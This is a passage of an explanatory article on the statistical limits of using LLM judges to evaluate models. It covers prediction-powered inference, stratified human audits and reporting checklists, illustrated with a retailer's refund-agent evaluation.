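For this judge, ρ² is 0.375, so combining its verdicts with the human labels could never give a more precise estimate than 320 human labels alone, however many transcripts it scored. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when the verdicts are pass or fail and people label a random sample.

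The main theorem of the paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data" concerns judges that are no better than the model under test. If the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 answers, the judge is most useful when it rejects every wrong answer and also 100 right ones. Half of its 200 rejections are then mistaken, but ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, is 0.44, so each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead accepts every answer, it is still wrong on 100 answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

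Dorner and colleagues have in mind new models that outperform their judges, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. But their condition depends only on two percentages, so the limit can apply even if the judge runs on a much stronger model. For example, it applies if the refund agent handles 95 percent of conversations well and the judge agrees with the staff on 93 percent. The judge is then wrong about 7 percent of conversations, while the agent fails in only 5 percent.

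A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model under test can save more human labels. If its error rate is ε times the model's, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. For example, if the judge errs on 5 percent of answers and the model gets 20 percent wrong, ε is 0.25 and the limit is a factor of eight. The actual gain is usually smaller. The next table shows how many labels 200 random labels would be worth with better judges, assuming a true pass rate of 50 percent.

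| Sensitivity and specificity | ρ² | Worth with 1,000 judged transcripts | Worth with unlimited judged transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.375 | 291 | 320 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.64 | 429 | 556 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.81 | 615 | 1,053 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.92 | 862 | 2,551 |

A very good judge is thus worth running on far more than 1,000 transcripts, while a mediocre one gains almost nothing from extra volume.

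On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found gains above two only when the leading judges of 2024 assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's gains on MT-Bench were always below two. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a plain right or wrong, raised the gains somewhat. The theorem isn't specific to these judges, which are now old. As judges improve, the models they assess improve too, so the ratio of their mistakes may change little.

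The same paper explains why raw scores can rank strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and a model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer lowers the model's score because it differs from the judge's wrong one. If all the models tested are better than the judge in this way, the raw scores rank them in exactly the reverse order.

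### Spending the labels

If a judge saves so few labels, a team might do better to audit the outputs directly and choose carefully which ones people read. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model on each benchmark. Using a judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

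A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 judged 89 percent of the answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B correctly and cut the labels needed by about a third. After counting the cost of judge calls, using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five pairs of judge and judged model, the break-even price of a label ranged from $0.34 to $21.55.

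But Choi and colleagues corrected the judges with a Rogan-Gladen estimate, the least precise method in the worked example. The retailer's judge would also fail their test, with a ratio of 0.63, where anything below 1 means a loss. PPI++ gets a gain of 1.45 from the same judge. Their count of 6 in 56 shows how seldom the Rogan-Gladen correction helps. PPI++ would probably have saved some labels in many more pairs, though few pairs would have come close to the large savings that people hope for from a judge.

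For the direct audit, they grouped answers by the tested model's stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group against the answer key, which stood in for human labels, and weighted each group's result by its size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it is only used to form the groups. Suppose 900 of the retailer's transcripts are in a high-confidence group and 100 in a low-confidence one. If staff pass 45 of 50 from the first and 25 of 50 from the second, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 percent. Pooling the 100 labels without weighting would give 70 percent.

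The way labels are divided among groups strongly affects the error in the estimated score. GPT-5.5 had a true score of 80.5 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size and 4.56 points when every group got the same number, compared with about 2.8 points for a simple random sample. Without using a judge, proportional groups were therefore as accurate as a random sample of about 250 labels, while equal groups were as accurate as one of about 73. Equal groups did worse because most answers were in one large group, which got too few labels.

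*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents a software library that applies PPI++ within each group, which helps when a judge is good at one kind of task and bad at another. The library can also send people the outputs on which the judge is least certain, as long as it records each output's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. In the paper's test case, a judge labeled 65.5 percent of 568 conversations risky, while experts labeled 52.5 percent risky. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59, so by the formula for PPI++, combining 100 random human labels with the judge's scores would give an estimate about as precise as 140 human labels alone.

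Lee and colleagues derive a separate rule for dividing the labels when using Rogan-Gladen. The ratio of bad to good outputs in the calibration set should be about (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]. In the worked example, this means 107 bad transcripts and 93 good ones, which hardly changes the margin. If the true rate were 90 percent, the rule would give about 50 bad and 150 good, and the margin would drop from 0.097 to 0.084. But the staff can't know which transcripts are bad before reading them. To find 50, they would have to read about 500, and those 500 labels alone would give a margin of 0.026.

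Before collecting any labels, a team can estimate how useful they would be by guessing ρ² from a similar judge. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Merad and colleagues suggest having about 50 labels to use the usual interval formulas, and using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, for smaller sets.

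As with any test of a judge, the team needs fresh transcripts for the calibration set. If it reuses transcripts from tuning the judge's prompt, the correction will be too small.

A retailer that repeats the evaluation every week also runs many tests, so false alarms add up. The library by Merad and colleagues includes intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them, but these intervals are wider in any single week.

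### What to report

Arawjo offers a checklist for studies that mix human and model scores. Combined with Fiedler's diagnostics, it suggests that a report of judged results should state:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and how the team built and tested it
- the raw score, the corrected score with its confidence interval, and the method of correction
- how many outputs the judge scored and how many people labelled, for each system under test
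- how the team chose the outputs for labelling, including any departure from a random draw
- who the raters were, how well they agreed, and how the team combined their labels
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and its correlation with the human labels
- the effective number of labels, so that readers can see what the judge contributed
- confirmation that nobody used the calibration set to tune the judge

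A report that compares two systems should also give the corrected difference between their scores with its own interval, since readers can't reliably work out that interval from the two separate ones.

The retailer's main result could then read: "The agent handled an estimated 50 percent of refund conversations well (95 percent interval, 44 to 56). The judge passed 60 percent of 1,000 transcripts. We corrected this figure with PPI++, using 200 other transcripts that we drew at random from the same pool and our staff labelled. The judge accepted 90 of the 100 transcripts that staff labelled good and rejected 70 of the 100 they labelled bad. Combining the 200 labels with the judge's scores gave an estimate about as precise as 290 labels would have given without the judge."
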